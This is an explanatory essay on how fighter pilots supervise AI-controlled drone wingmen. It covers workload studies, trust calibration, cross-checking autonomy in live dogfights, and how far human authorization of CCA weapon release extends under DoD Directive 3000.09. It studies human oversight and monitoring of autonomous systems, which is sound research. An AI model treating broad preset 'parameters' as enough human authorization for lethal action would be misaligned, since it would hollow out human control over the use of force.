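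People normally fill in a workload questionnaire after the task, so one rating may cover both a quiet half-hour and ninety frantic seconds. Researchers can get a continuous record by measuring heart rhythm, pupil size or electrical activity in the brain. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* describes an attempt to estimate workload from bodily signals while people flew a simulator and answered requests from drones. However, these signals also change for reasons other than workload. Fear or a hard turn can raise a pilot's heart rate, and pupils widen in dim light.

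Researchers can also add a small secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If people respond more slowly, the main task has probably left them with less spare attention. This method comes closest to testing the commander view because it measures spare attention, though the secondary task also uses some of it.

### When load falls

In an experiment described in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people either did the detailed steering of a robot swarm themselves or left it to a robot helper that worked somewhat like a sheepdog. Average workload on a 21-point scale was 11.87 with direct steering and 9.66 with the helper, about a fifth lower. Participants still had to watch the shape of the swarm and decide when to change commands.

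Grouping drones can help in a similar way. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, ground operators found three drones fairly manageable but found it harder to manage more than six. They could put drones into teams and manage each team's behavior instead of directing every aircraft separately. The Rafale trial, in which an AI offered to take over the flying, also produced slightly lower workload ratings, although practice may explain some of the difference.

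Delegation doesn't save an F-22 pilot the work of steering a CCA by hand, because nobody would have asked the pilot to do that. The relevant comparison for that pilot is between flying with drones and flying without them.

### Nine pilots and a computer model

The US Air Force modeled this comparison several years ago, starting from an experiment called Autonomy for Air Combat Missions. Nine experienced former military pilots each flew four fights in a simulated cockpit. In each fight, the pilot flew a fighter and directed three drones against four enemy aircraft, with ten minutes before a friendly bomber arrived and became vulnerable.

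Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, timed the pilots' actions from video and built a computer model of the job. They scored each task for its demands on a pilot's vision, hearing, thinking and movement, then added the scores of tasks done at the same time. They treated totals above 60 as overload. Average load was 33.83 without drones and 42.34 with them. But pilots did much better in the fight with drones, when an average of 1.58 enemy aircraft survived, compared with 3.78 without them.

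Workload averaged well below 60 but briefly reached 61 when a radio call came in during an attack. Andrews and colleagues concluded that pilots might delay or mishandle radio calls at such moments. This is worrying because pilots often get information by radio that the software lacks. In the rescue over the sea, for example, the pilot checked the software's estimate by radioing the approaching jet.

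In *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Andrews (2020) then varied how much the pilot delegated. The table gives averages from the simulated fights.

| What the pilot does | Average load | Enemy aircraft surviving, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fights alone, without drones | 33.83 | 3.78 |
| Fights, and directs each drone's turns and speed | 43.22 | 2.47 |
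| Fights, and gives drones goals such as intercepting a target | 42.73 | 1.78 |
| Fights, and tells drones to attack a target in their own way | 42.15 | 1.42 |
| Stays out of the fight and directs drones with a mixture of these commands | 19.77 | 1.95 |

The drones added about nine points of workload when the pilot directed every turn. Delegating whole attacks reduced this by only one point, but the team destroyed about one more enemy aircraft per fight.

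Andrews's assumptions explain part of this result. Directing a drone's turns took 40 seconds in the model, setting a goal took 10, and ordering an attack took 5, but all three were about equally demanding while they lasted. The simulated pilot also had other tasks throughout, so quicker orders barely changed the average workload. The model also assumed that the software would fight nearly as well as a pilot directing it.

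The nine pilots rated their workload on the NASA-TLX only for flights with drones, so their ratings couldn't show whether the model was right about how workload differed between flights with and without drones.

Workload dropped sharply only once, to 19.77, when the pilot stopped fighting. Andrews recommended this arrangement, partly because it mixed different kinds of command. But the mixture can't explain much of the drop, because workload was above 42 for each kind of command when the pilot used only that kind while also fighting. The drop is much better evidence for taking a job away from the pilot than for any particular way of delegating to drones.

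### Seventeen Army aviators

People in a more recent experiment also achieved more without feeling less busy. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study of 17 Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. They took the same kind of four-task computer test that the laboratory used in its work on displays and handoffs.

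The aviators did four trials of about five minutes each. They could turn on automation for any task at any time, or accept it when prompted after their performance slipped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in half the trials and 90 percent in the others. Aviators rated their workload several times during each trial, which avoids some problems of a single rating at the end.

Each 10-percent increase in the use of automation was associated with a gain of 1.06 points in the task score, but the estimated effect on perceived workload was almost exactly zero.

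Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, and so replaced the effort of doing a task with the effort of overseeing it. Bainbridge would have expected this. Their suggestion is still a guess, because the team recorded eye movements but didn't analyze them for the report.

Another possible explanation is that the aviators chose when to use the automation and may have used it most when they were busiest. In that case, it could have lowered their workload without the comparison showing it, because their workload would have been higher to begin with. Researchers could test this by turning the automation on at random times.

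The aviators' choices gave some support to the commander view. They handed the fuel-balancing task to automation in 59 of 68 trials and the joystick task in 51, but the radio in only 25 and the warning lights in 24. They mostly delegated the tasks that needed constant adjustment and kept the ones that involved listening and noticing. They also left automation on longer when they chose it themselves than when they turned it on after a prompt.

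But they used it about as much at 70 percent reliability as at 90 percent, and neither their general trust in automation nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used it. Ranes and colleagues think both levels may have seemed good enough. Treating 70 percent as good enough might be harmless in a computer test, but software that is wrong 30 percent of the time about which aircraft are hostile would be very dangerous.

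### Four CCAs and an F-16

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the real job. Scielzo and Lin put 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCAs. Half were military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience. Both researchers work for CAE USA, part of a company that sells flight simulators and training, and CAE paid for the study.

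Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defenses. Every mission had five contacts, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a score from 0 to 100 percent for how likely each contact was to be real, and participants were told to treat a score above 80 as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some scores misleading. Participants who doubted a score could check the data from individual drones. Afterwards, a message revealed whether the decision had been right.

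The second task involved fishing boats, which were harmless in two of the missions. In the other two, some boats turned hostile, and participants had to fly around the areas where the boats could detect them.

Participants followed more of the software's recommendations and identified more contacts correctly in missions where the recommendations were good or started well. On a scale of 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in those missions and 2.37 in the ones where the recommendations were bad or started badly. The first few recommendations seemed to set the level of trust for the whole mission, and later changes in accuracy didn't alter it much. Trust didn't carry over from one mission to the next.

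Workload had a much less consistent effect. In one mission with hostile boats, where the first three recommendations were bad, participants who reported higher workload followed less of the advice (a correlation of −0.51, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) and identified fewer contacts correctly (−0.45). Scielzo and Lin found no significant link like this in the other three missions.

Those correlations don't show what caused what. High workload may have led people to ignore the tablet, or people who distrusted the tablet may have made more work for themselves by checking each drone's data. Rejecting only the bad advice should have made the busier participants more accurate, so they probably also rejected some good advice or made mistakes of their own.

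The experiment has other weaknesses. Workload ratings were significantly higher in only one of the two missions with hostile boats, and Scielzo and Lin acknowledge that the boats may not have been demanding enough. The experimenters lost much of the physiological data because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands and because they made mistakes. The paper's table of missions is also inconsistent with its description of the results about which recommendations were wrong in the two missions with harmless boats. The description is probably right, because it fits the trust ratings.

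The study also had no missions without drones, and none in which participants had to steer the drones by hand. We can learn a good deal from it about the effects of bad advice, but not whether delegation lowers a pilot's workload.

### What busy operators do

Critics of the commander view expect busy pilots to approve whatever the drones suggest. The Army study offers some support for this, since aviators were more likely to follow a prompt to turn on automation when they were busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.78 when they followed the prompt and 15.85 when they didn't. But in the F-16 simulator, the busier participants followed less of the advice, at least in that one mission.

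An earlier CAE experiment found no difference. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people use simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Only five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each participant flew some missions with four drones and others with eight. The software suggested flight paths, some of which led into smoke or out of the search area.

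Participants found 91 percent of the survivors with four drones but only 83 percent with eight. The averages for each drone imply that total deliveries rose only from about 15 to 16 per mission, even though participants gave more instructions overall. Average effort ratings rose from about 51 to 57 out of 100, just short of statistical significance. Participants with eight drones also had to search almost twice the area for the same number of survivors, so the number of drones may not have caused the drop in the share found.

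Even with eight drones, people didn't start approving recommendations blindly. Across all the missions, they read 81 percent of the sets of recommendations before deciding. Of the sets they didn't read, they rejected 96 and accepted 23.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. In the Army study, accepting a prompt reduced the aviator's work. In the F-16, a recommendation to attack added to the participant's work, and the first three recommendations had been wrong. Perhaps busy people choose whichever response takes the least effort, unless they have a strong reason to distrust it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the approval rule is very important, because under management by exception the response that takes the least effort is to do nothing, which lets the drone go ahead.

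None of these experiments shows what happens when a pilot is truly overloaded. Hartzler and colleagues thought their participants checked so often because the workload was fairly low. They predict, plausibly, that continuous overload would force people to comply even with software they don't trust. The Patriot shootdowns remain the most serious real example of people accepting a machine's judgment under pressure, but having too many machines to direct was not the cause.

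People seem to check drones' reports less when several events happen at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of search missions with several small drones to 78 people recruited online and seven with drone expertise. When one drone reported an event, more than 80 percent of the online participants checked its video or wanted to. When two drones reported events together, only about 20 percent looked at both videos. The typical workload rating was also higher, at about 85 compared with 66 to 72.5 for single events. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing default acceptance, although the participants were watching recordings and couldn't intervene.

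Handing a drone to someone else in the middle of a fight may not make an overloaded pilot feel less busy right away. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of moving drones and asked which color of drone had disappeared. After the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the number had been at that lower level all along. Larger cuts removed this effect. The differences were modest, and naming the color of a missing drone is very different from managing a CCA.

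### Drowning in data

Lieutenant General Cropsey warned at a military simulation and training conference on December 1, 2026, that the Air Force may end up "drowning people in the data" once all of it is connected, Trevithick reports. He described a person in the middle of the battle who receives data from every kind of sensor and has to decide where to look and what to shoot. This was an expert's judgment about a future system, not a measurement, but Cropsey helps run the office that buys these aircraft, so he has little reason to exaggerate their problems. His warning also fits the Air Force's model, in which incoming radio calls pushed the pilot over the limit.

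Cropsey wants pilots to face simple, intuitive decisions, and he gave the example of a phone, which is extremely complex inside but turns on at a touch. Companies are already selling products with this aim. *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (Sampson, 2026) describes a BAE Systems helmet display designed to let fighter pilots act as one-person command centers.

A designer can simplify a pilot's decision in two very different ways. One is to make it easier to find facts and give orders, for example by putting each drone's remaining fuel next to its symbol or replacing five taps with one. This saves effort and leaves the judgment to the pilot. The other is to hide uncertainty. Suppose the software estimates that a fast contact that hasn't answered an IFF query is 80 percent likely to be hostile. If the tablet shows only a red triangle, the pilot can decide much faster but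 can't see the 20 percent chance that the contact isn't hostile, which is the best reason to hesitate.

The phone is a good model for simplifying controls, but not for hiding the system's uncertainty from the pilot. People can ignore what happens inside their phones because they don't have to make decisions about it. A pilot has to decide whether 80 percent certainty is enough to justify a shot, and the answer may be different over open sea than near an airliner's route.

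Scielzo and Lin's tablet reduced the data from four drones to one score per contact, which is much the kind of simplicity Cropsey wants. Participants did well when the score was right but much worse when it was misleading, even though they could open each drone's data on the same tablet. Access to the details therefore does not protect pilots' judgment unless they also have a reason and enough time to look at them.

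In two of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's search-drone recordings, one drone correctly reported finding a person while another wrongly reported mist. Among the online participants, 64 percent understood both drones' actions when the display gave a brief explanation, compared with 48 percent when it gave a detailed one. But the brief explanations didn't make the job feel easier. The typical workload rating was 86 with brief explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones.

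The experts could also understand what the drones were doing without noticing their mistakes. With the brief explanations, six of the seven experts understood what both drones were doing, but only two noticed that one drone was wrong. In another recording, five of the seven accepted a drone's claim to have found a person who wasn't there. The experts who missed these errors had experience with drones, but seven people are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

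The display gave a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence was low. The software's confidence about the mist was high, so the display left out details that might have raised doubts. A CCA tablet might well use the same rule, which is a sensible way to save attention.

An air force could let pilots choose some exceptions before takeoff and still keep most of the simplicity. For example, a pilot protecting a rescue helicopter could have the tablet always show the evidence for a "hostile" label near the helicopter, however confident the software is. The pilot would spend a few seconds reading it, but only for contacts where a mistake in either direction could kill someone.

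## Whether pilots check the automation too much or too little

A mission manager has to divide attention between the mission, such as where the enemy is heading, and whether the machines are working as they should. Each cross-check, such as reading the evidence behind a "hostile" label, takes the pilot's full attention while it lasts. Constant checking leaves little time for the mission, but a pilot who hardly checks may plan around a drone that has already gone wrong.

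Suppose a drone occasionally drifts toward a border that it must not cross. The pilot has 30 seconds to notice, and each check takes 3 seconds. If the pilot checks at regular intervals and always recognizes the drift, the costs and benefits are:

| Interval between checks of each drone | Pilot's time spent on one drone | Pilot's time spent on four drones | Drifts caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
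| 10 seconds | 30% | 120% | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| 2 minutes | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |

Checking every 10 seconds catches no more drifts than checking every 30 and takes up three times as much of the pilot's time. Checking four drones that often would take more time than the pilot has. Checking every two minutes takes little time but misses three drifts out of four. These numbers are invented, and a real pilot has a harder problem because nobody knows in advance how quickly the next fault will become serious. Spending 40 percent of a fight looking for a fault that occurs once a year would also be foolish.

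### Trust that fits the machine

How often a pilot should check the machine depends on how much trust it deserves. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, distinguishes two errors. Too much trust leads to misuse, which is deferring to the machine when one shouldn't, and too little leads to disuse, which is not using it when one should. Taylor works for SoarTech, the company that measured pilots' trust for DARPA's ACE program.

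Taylor takes an exact test for both mistakes from Okamura and Yamada. It compares three probabilities: the machine's actual chance of succeeding at a task, the person's chance of succeeding by hand, and the person's estimate of the machine's chance.

over-trust: estimate of the machine > person's own chance > machine's actual chance

under-trust: estimate of the machine < person's own chance < machine's actual chance

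Suppose a pilot identifies aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time and thinks the drones' software is correct 90 percent of the time. Over open sea, the software is actually correct 95 percent of the time, so the pilot is right to rely on it despite slightly underestimating it. Near a busy airport, it is correct only 60 percent of the time, so the pilot trusts it too much. The pilot's trust is the same in both places, so measuring trust alone couldn't show which case was the mistake.

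The pilot's own chance of success changes too. While dodging a missile, the same pilot might identify only half of all aircraft correctly, so software that is right 60 percent of the time would do better. The busy Army aviators may therefore have accepted automation more readily out of complacency or as a sensible response to doing worse by hand.

The test is about who should do a task, so it doesn't show how often a pilot should check a machine that is doing it. A pilot can be right to leave identification to the software but wrong never to check its results. In Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), Lauren Reinerman-Jones, a senior scientist at SoarTech, described the goal more broadly as "using autonomy the right amount at the right time".

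### Measuring trust from behavior

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, but their answers may have little to do with how they act. In the Army study by Ranes and colleagues, aviators' stated trust didn't predict how much they used the automation.

ACE therefore also recorded pilots' behavior. Dan Javorsek, who then ran the program, told Aerospace Testing International that a major metric was the time between disengagements, which are moments when the pilot takes control from the software. Javorsek borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers count the miles between a driver's interventions.

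Average minutes per disengagement are harder to interpret as a measure of a pilot's trust than of a car's performance. If software makes five serious mistakes in 100 minutes, one pilot might take over five times, each time at a mistake. Another might also take over five times, but only when the software is flying well. Both average 20 minutes per disengagement, even though the first pilot has nearly perfect judgment and the second dangerously misses every mistake.

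A record of a pilot never taking over is just as hard to interpret. Edwards Air Force Base reported no disengagements in the X-62A dogfights, which is good evidence for the software if the safety pilots were watching closely. The same record from a bored squadron pilot would be much weaker evidence. A briefing on trust from the US aviation regulator, FAA (2022), makes a similar point about cars. It presents miles per disengagement as a way to verify performance and build trust, but cites RAND's warning that miles alone are not enough and adds that building trust also takes operator engagement.

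Eye tracking gives more information about what pilots do between takeovers. ACE's researchers used it to compare the time pilots spent looking outside with the time they spent on the battle-management task. A pilot who keeps looking up probably doubts the software, but may also look up because the enemy aircraft is outside or because a dogfight is more interesting than a screen.

Performance on the battle-management task helps to separate these cases. If pilots look up a lot and do worse on that task, the checking is interfering with it, whatever the reason for the checking. But good performance doesn't prove that their trust is well calibrated, because a pilot can do the task well while the jet is heading for the ground.

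Researchers disagree about whether bodily signals are a good measure of trust. DARPA said the sensors in its test cockpits gave clues to whether a pilot trusted the AI. Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their analysis because they regard them as signs of arousal, which reflects stress more directly than trust. Their objection seems especially strong in a dogfight, where a pilot who trusts the software completely will still be under stress.

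### Nine pilots in live dogfights

The flights took place in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers that belong to the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. An evaluation pilot sat in the back and worked on the battle-management task while the jet maneuvered against an opponent, which exposed the pilot to real hard turns and real danger. According to Leonida (2021), in *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out.

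*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-documented experiment from this research. Nine pilots took part in nine short live-flight scenarios. In each, the pilot did a "mission manager task" while monitoring an autonomous agent that, for the purposes of the exercise, was flying their aircraft in a dogfight. The Air Force Test Pilot School paid for the research and supplied the pilots.

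Highland and colleagues recorded eye movements, workload and performance on the manager task. They identified three possible indicators of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: how often the pilot disengaged the autonomy, what share of attention the pilot spent cross-checking it, and how high the pilot's workload was. They used traditional trust questionnaires to validate these indicators.

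That improves on asking pilots about their trust after landing, because a system could respond to a change in trust during the flight. But the study doesn't show whether the pilots checked the right amount. Highland and colleagues left it to future research to classify the trust they measured as appropriate, too high or too low. A year earlier, Halldale reported that SoarTech's next step would be much the same task, comparing pilots' trust with what the dogfighting software could actually do.

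Validation by questionnaire is also less convincing because Ranes and colleagues found that what aviators said differed from what they did. The two results may be compatible, since a live dogfight, unlike a computer test, puts people at risk. But if the questionnaires are poor guides to reliance, agreement with them does little to show that the new indicators are good.

Nine pilots flying nine scenarios each would give up to 81 runs, but the sample would still be only nine people, and they are not typical pilots. Test pilots learn to look for faults in unproven aircraft, so they may check the automation more than a squadron pilot would after six uneventful months with the same software.

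The safety pilot is another problem, because a person at the controls would be unlikely to carry out an input that was going to crash the jet. The software may therefore have seemed safer to the evaluation pilots than it was. Some may also have felt free to look down at their screens because they trusted the safety pilot, and eye trackers can't distinguish that from trust in the software.

*An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), a master's thesis at Iowa, examined how a pilot's workload changes between phases of a dogfight and with factors such as the distance between the jets and their relative position. A fixed rule for when to check the automation would ignore these differences. A glance that does no harm while the jets are five miles apart may interrupt something important a few seconds before they meet, when a software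 mistake would also be most dangerous.

The Test Pilot School continued the work in January 2023 with a simulator event, the ACE Trust Capstone, to test how well pilots and AI agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A, which AI can fly without a person relaying its commands.

### Guiding the pilot's attention

If a computer can detect during a flight that a pilot is checking the automation too much or too little, it can also try to correct the problem. SoarTech tested several cues in a virtual-reality version of a helmet display. One showed the software's assessment of whether the fight was going well, evenly or badly. Another showed an estimated chance of winning, such as 75 percent in the next 30 seconds. A third was meant to warn pilots of upcoming hard turns.

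Taylor reports that pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the fight was going badly. The estimated chance of winning was difficult to calculate and would help only if it was reliable. Pilots using it to decide whether to trust the software would also have to decide whether to trust the estimate. The software also changed its assessment several times a second, so designers had to slow the display enough for people to follow it.

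Earlier research supports both continuous displays and occasional cues. McGuirl and Sarter found that people calibrated their trust better with a continuously updated display of a system's confidence than with a single figure for its overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada gave people a cue only when their trust seemed to need correcting, and every kind of cue they tried worked better than none. Occasional cues look more practical for a pilot who has to fly a fighter and manage four drones, because four confidence displays would add four more things to check.

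In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system for calibrating pilots' attention during live combat maneuvers. Pilots worked on tasks related to the fight, with and without the system, while autonomous agents appeared to fly the jet. They measured the pilots' eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, performance and trust rose and workload fell. ACE paid for part of the research.

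This is the most encouraging evidence that designers can improve how pilots check the automation. The pilots' workload fell while their performance improved, which suggests that they had been wasting some of their attention, perhaps by checking when they didn't need to. If they could only trade attention between the machine and the mission, they would have had to neglect one to do better at the other.

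The rise in trust is less clearly a success, since it was an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before. These agents too were only "simulated to be in control", so the pilots' trust may have depended more on how convincing the simulation was than on the quality of any software. A stricter test would include agents that fly badly. A good attention system should make pilots trust those agents less, and performance might still improve because the pilots would take over sooner.

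### Whose aircraft the machine flies

In all these flights, the software appeared to fly the pilot's own jet, whereas an F-22 pilot working with CCAs flies the jet by hand and delegates the flying of other aircraft. Both arrangements make the pilot a mission manager, but one probably leads pilots to check the automation more and the other less.

A pilot aboard an aircraft flown by software will feel a bad turn immediately and may die from it, so the likely mistake is to check the software too much. With a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), the likely mistake is to check too little, because the drone may be miles away and out of sight, and its mistakes may not affect the pilot for several minutes. The pilot can't feel it bank the wrong way and has to look at a tablet to find out. The tablet shows the drone's own data, so unlike the view from a cockpit, it isn't independent of the software.

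The measurements also don't transfer directly from the L-29 to the F-22. In the L-29, it was clear when a pilot disengaged the autonomy. An F-22 pilot has no stick for a CCA and can only send it a new order. The pilot might do so after losing faith in the drone or because the plan has changed. The cross-check ratio compared watching the autonomy with managing the battle, so it also needs a category for flying, which takes up much of an F-22 pilot's time.

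ACE's arrangement remains relevant to crewed fighters that can fly themselves. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a late 2025 test in which AI flew the X-62A, with test pilots aboard, to evade a simulated surface-to-air missile. A pilot can hardly cross-check a maneuver like that while it is happening, so most of the checking has to come earlier, when the pilot decides whether to switch the system on.

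The Iowa laboratory has also flown something closer to a CCA mission. In Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024), a battle manager aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled jets. Researchers could repeat Highland's measurements with a pilot who flies the L-39 and directs the other two jets, to test whether people check a distant drone less than the jet they are sitting in.

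### One faulty drone among four

For now, the best evidence on how pilots watch several CCAs comes from a simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues to test whether one unreliable machine makes people distrust the others, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. Earlier tests took place only in laboratory settings.

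Thirteen current and retired fighter pilots, with experience in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each went through six scenarios. In each, they watched four collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) for errors, reported anything odd, and chose one to strike a ground target. One CCA was faulty in four of the scenarios, and none was faulty in the other two.

The faulty drone didn't significantly lower pilots' trust in the other three, but it raised their workload. Pilots who trusted a drone more tended to report less workload from it. Lyons and colleagues also gave some of the drones different names and suggested they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots distinguish between them, but it made no detectable difference.

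These results suggest that experienced pilots can calibrate their trust in each drone separately, as a manager of several aircraft needs to do. Lyons stressed that this was one small study and that others need to repeat it. With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest pull-down effect.

In CAE's experiment with an F-16 simulator, by contrast, a few bad recommendations early on seemed to lower trust for a whole mission. The displays may explain the difference. CAE's tablet merged data from the four drones, so a bad score cast doubt on all of them, whereas Lyons's pilots watched individual aircraft and could blame the right one. If this explanation is correct, combining everything into a single recommendation makes the screen easier to read but makes it harder for pilots to calibrate their trust.

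Trusting each drone separately isn't always right, however. A fuel leak in one drone gives the pilot no reason to doubt the others. But if one mistakes an airliner for a bomber, and all four run the same mission software, the other three would probably make the same mistake. The pilot should then trust all of them less on that task, so the pull-down effect would be good judgment. To respond correctly, a pilot needs to know whether the fault lies in one aircraft or in the shared software.

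The extra workload also affects span of control. A pilot may be able to manage four healthy drones, but not three healthy ones and a fourth that needs constant watching. Sending the faulty drone home could make the team stronger, even with one fewer aircraft.

### Whether a program should try to raise trust

DARPA says that ACE "seeks to increase trust in combat autonomy" and that it will measure, calibrate, increase and predict that trust. Calibrating trust means increasing it only if pilots trust the software too little; if they trust it too much, as Patriot crews did in 2003, calibration means lowering trust. Taylor acknowledges that a system must sometimes tell its user to trust it less, and calls this counterintuitive.

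There is a good case for raising trust in some systems. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) concerns software that takes control of a fighter to keep it from hitting the ground. The researchers worked with test pilots to find out which qualities of the system could increase trust and so reduce crashes. A pilot who distrusts the system may switch it off and be unprotected when it is needed. The software has one narrow job, and it intervenes when the pilot would otherwise probably die. If it does that job reliably, more trust is almost certainly better.

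CCAs have much broader jobs. The same drone may be excellent at keeping formation, fairly good at finding radars and poor at identifying disguised enemy aircraft. An air force that simply wanted its pilots to trust CCAs more would be asking them to ignore these differences. DARPA's goal of increasing trust was more reasonable in 2019, when many pilots probably doubted that AI could fight at all and needed persuading to try it. That goal becomes riskier as the software improves and fails less often.

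Managers who judge a program by rising trust may also mistake complacency for success. For example, two squadrons might use the same software. Pilots in the first rate their trust at 4.5 out of 5 and intervene in 10 percent of cases, whether the software is right or wrong. Pilots in the second rate their trust at 3.5, but intervene in 80 percent of the cases where the software is wrong and 5 percent of those where it is right. The second squadron uses the software far better despite reporting less trust in it.

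The gap between those two intervention rates would be a better target than the trust rating, but measuring it requires deliberately introducing faults, as Lyons and colleagues did with their unreliable drone.

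## Who decides when an uncrewed aircraft fires

A pilot's checks on a drone matter most just before it fires a missile. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire one, over the Mojave Desert. It launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that fighters use against distant aircraft. The missile was inert and the target was simulated, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).

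The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* contains two descriptions of the firing that seem to conflict. The Air Force promises that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". But General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most critical weapons programs, said such tests show that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

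Both can be true if "employ" means deciding to use a weapon and White's "sequence" means the steps after that decision. Suppose a pilot selects an enemy fighter on the tablet and authorizes an attack. The software can then fly the drone into range, pass the target's position to the missile and wait for a good moment to release it. The pilot has decided whether the fighter is a target and whether to shoot at it now, and may also have set conditions, such as holding fire if it turns for home. UK Defence Journal interprets the announcement similarly, with a human setting the parameters and authorizing the attack while the aircraft carries out parts of the sequence.

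The announcement doesn't specify how much a single authorization can cover. A pilot who approves one missile against one aircraft has clearly decided to release a weapon, and a pilot who approves four missiles against four aircraft arguably has too. Someone could even claim that a planner who marked out an area that morning, and told the drones to attack anything hostile inside it, had made the decision for every missile they fired. The word "parameters" allows that reading, though it would remove most of the promise's meaning.

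The test is good evidence that a human order can reach a missile through a CCA, but it provides no evidence about how well a busy pilot would choose the order. Engineers first flew the jet with an inert missile to see how it handled, then used simulations to check that it carried out an operator's weapon commands precisely. The July shot tested the whole chain with a real launch, but the target was digital, so nobody had to work out who was in the other aircraft. The Air Force didn't disclose where the operator sat, what the parameters were, or how long before the launch the operator approved it.

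### Three ways to authorize a shot

Suppose an F-22 pilot and two CCAs are protecting a radar plane, and four enemy fighters approach in formation. The pilot could authorize the drones to fire in at least three ways. The times below are invented to show how the arrangements differ.

**Approval of each shot.** The pilot handles the fighters one at a time:

1. A drone tracks the leading fighter, and its software proposes a shot.
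2. The tablet displays the contact, the evidence that it is hostile, and which drone would fire.
3. The pilot approves.
4. The drone moves into position, confirms that it is still tracking the same aircraft, and fires 20 seconds later.
5. The missile takes another 40 seconds to arrive.

The pilot knows which aircraft the missile is for and has seen recent evidence about it. If the fighter turns away during the first 20 seconds, the pilot can cancel. After launch, the pilot can do much less. The drone can stop sending the missile course corrections, but an AIM-120 has its own radar and may still find the fighter or something else. The pilot also has to go through these steps four times, perhaps while dodging a missile.

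**Approval of a target set.** The pilot marks the four fighters as a group and authorizes the drones to attack them. Software then decides which drone attacks which fighter, in what order, and when to fire. The last missile might hit five minutes after the pilot's decision.

The pilot knew who the four were at the start, but much can change in five minutes of an air battle. If a friendly jet chases one of the fighters and passes close to it, tracking software can swap their labels. The drone would then attack the friendly jet under an order that was correct when the pilot gave it. One of the fighters might also be damaged and heading home, and the pilot might prefer to save the missile. The pilot can still withdraw the order, or remove one aircraft from it, but no new request prompts the pilot to reconsider.

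**Preset limits.** Before takeoff, the pilot and the planners authorize the drones to attack any aircraft that enters a certain area between two and three o'clock, flies faster than 400 miles per hour and doesn't answer an IFF query. At ten to three, a drone detects an aircraft that meets these conditions, and fires.

Here humans made their decision hours before the shot. It covered a type of aircraft, and none of them had seen this particular one. The planners may have expected only enemies in the area, and they may have been right until a friendly jet with a failed identification friend or foe (IFF) system took a short cut through it. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado whose IFF had failed. A drone could also warn the pilot that it is about to fire and allow ten seconds for a veto, which would be management by exception. Without such a warning, no human takes part in the individual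 attack.

The Air Force's promise most naturally means that a human approves each shot. It can probably also include approval of a target set, since a human still picks out every aircraft that the drones attack. It doesn't include preset limits on any ordinary reading of "exclusively".

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these arrangements is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It contains an approval process for weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input, and doesn't ban them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also explains. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one defense official maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

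The directive requires that a weapon's commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How much outside approval the weapon needs depends mostly on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Software may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, and even decide the "timing of when to fire", so a CCA could fire "autonomously" in White's sense and still count as semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once somebody activates it, can select and attack targets without further intervention. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it.

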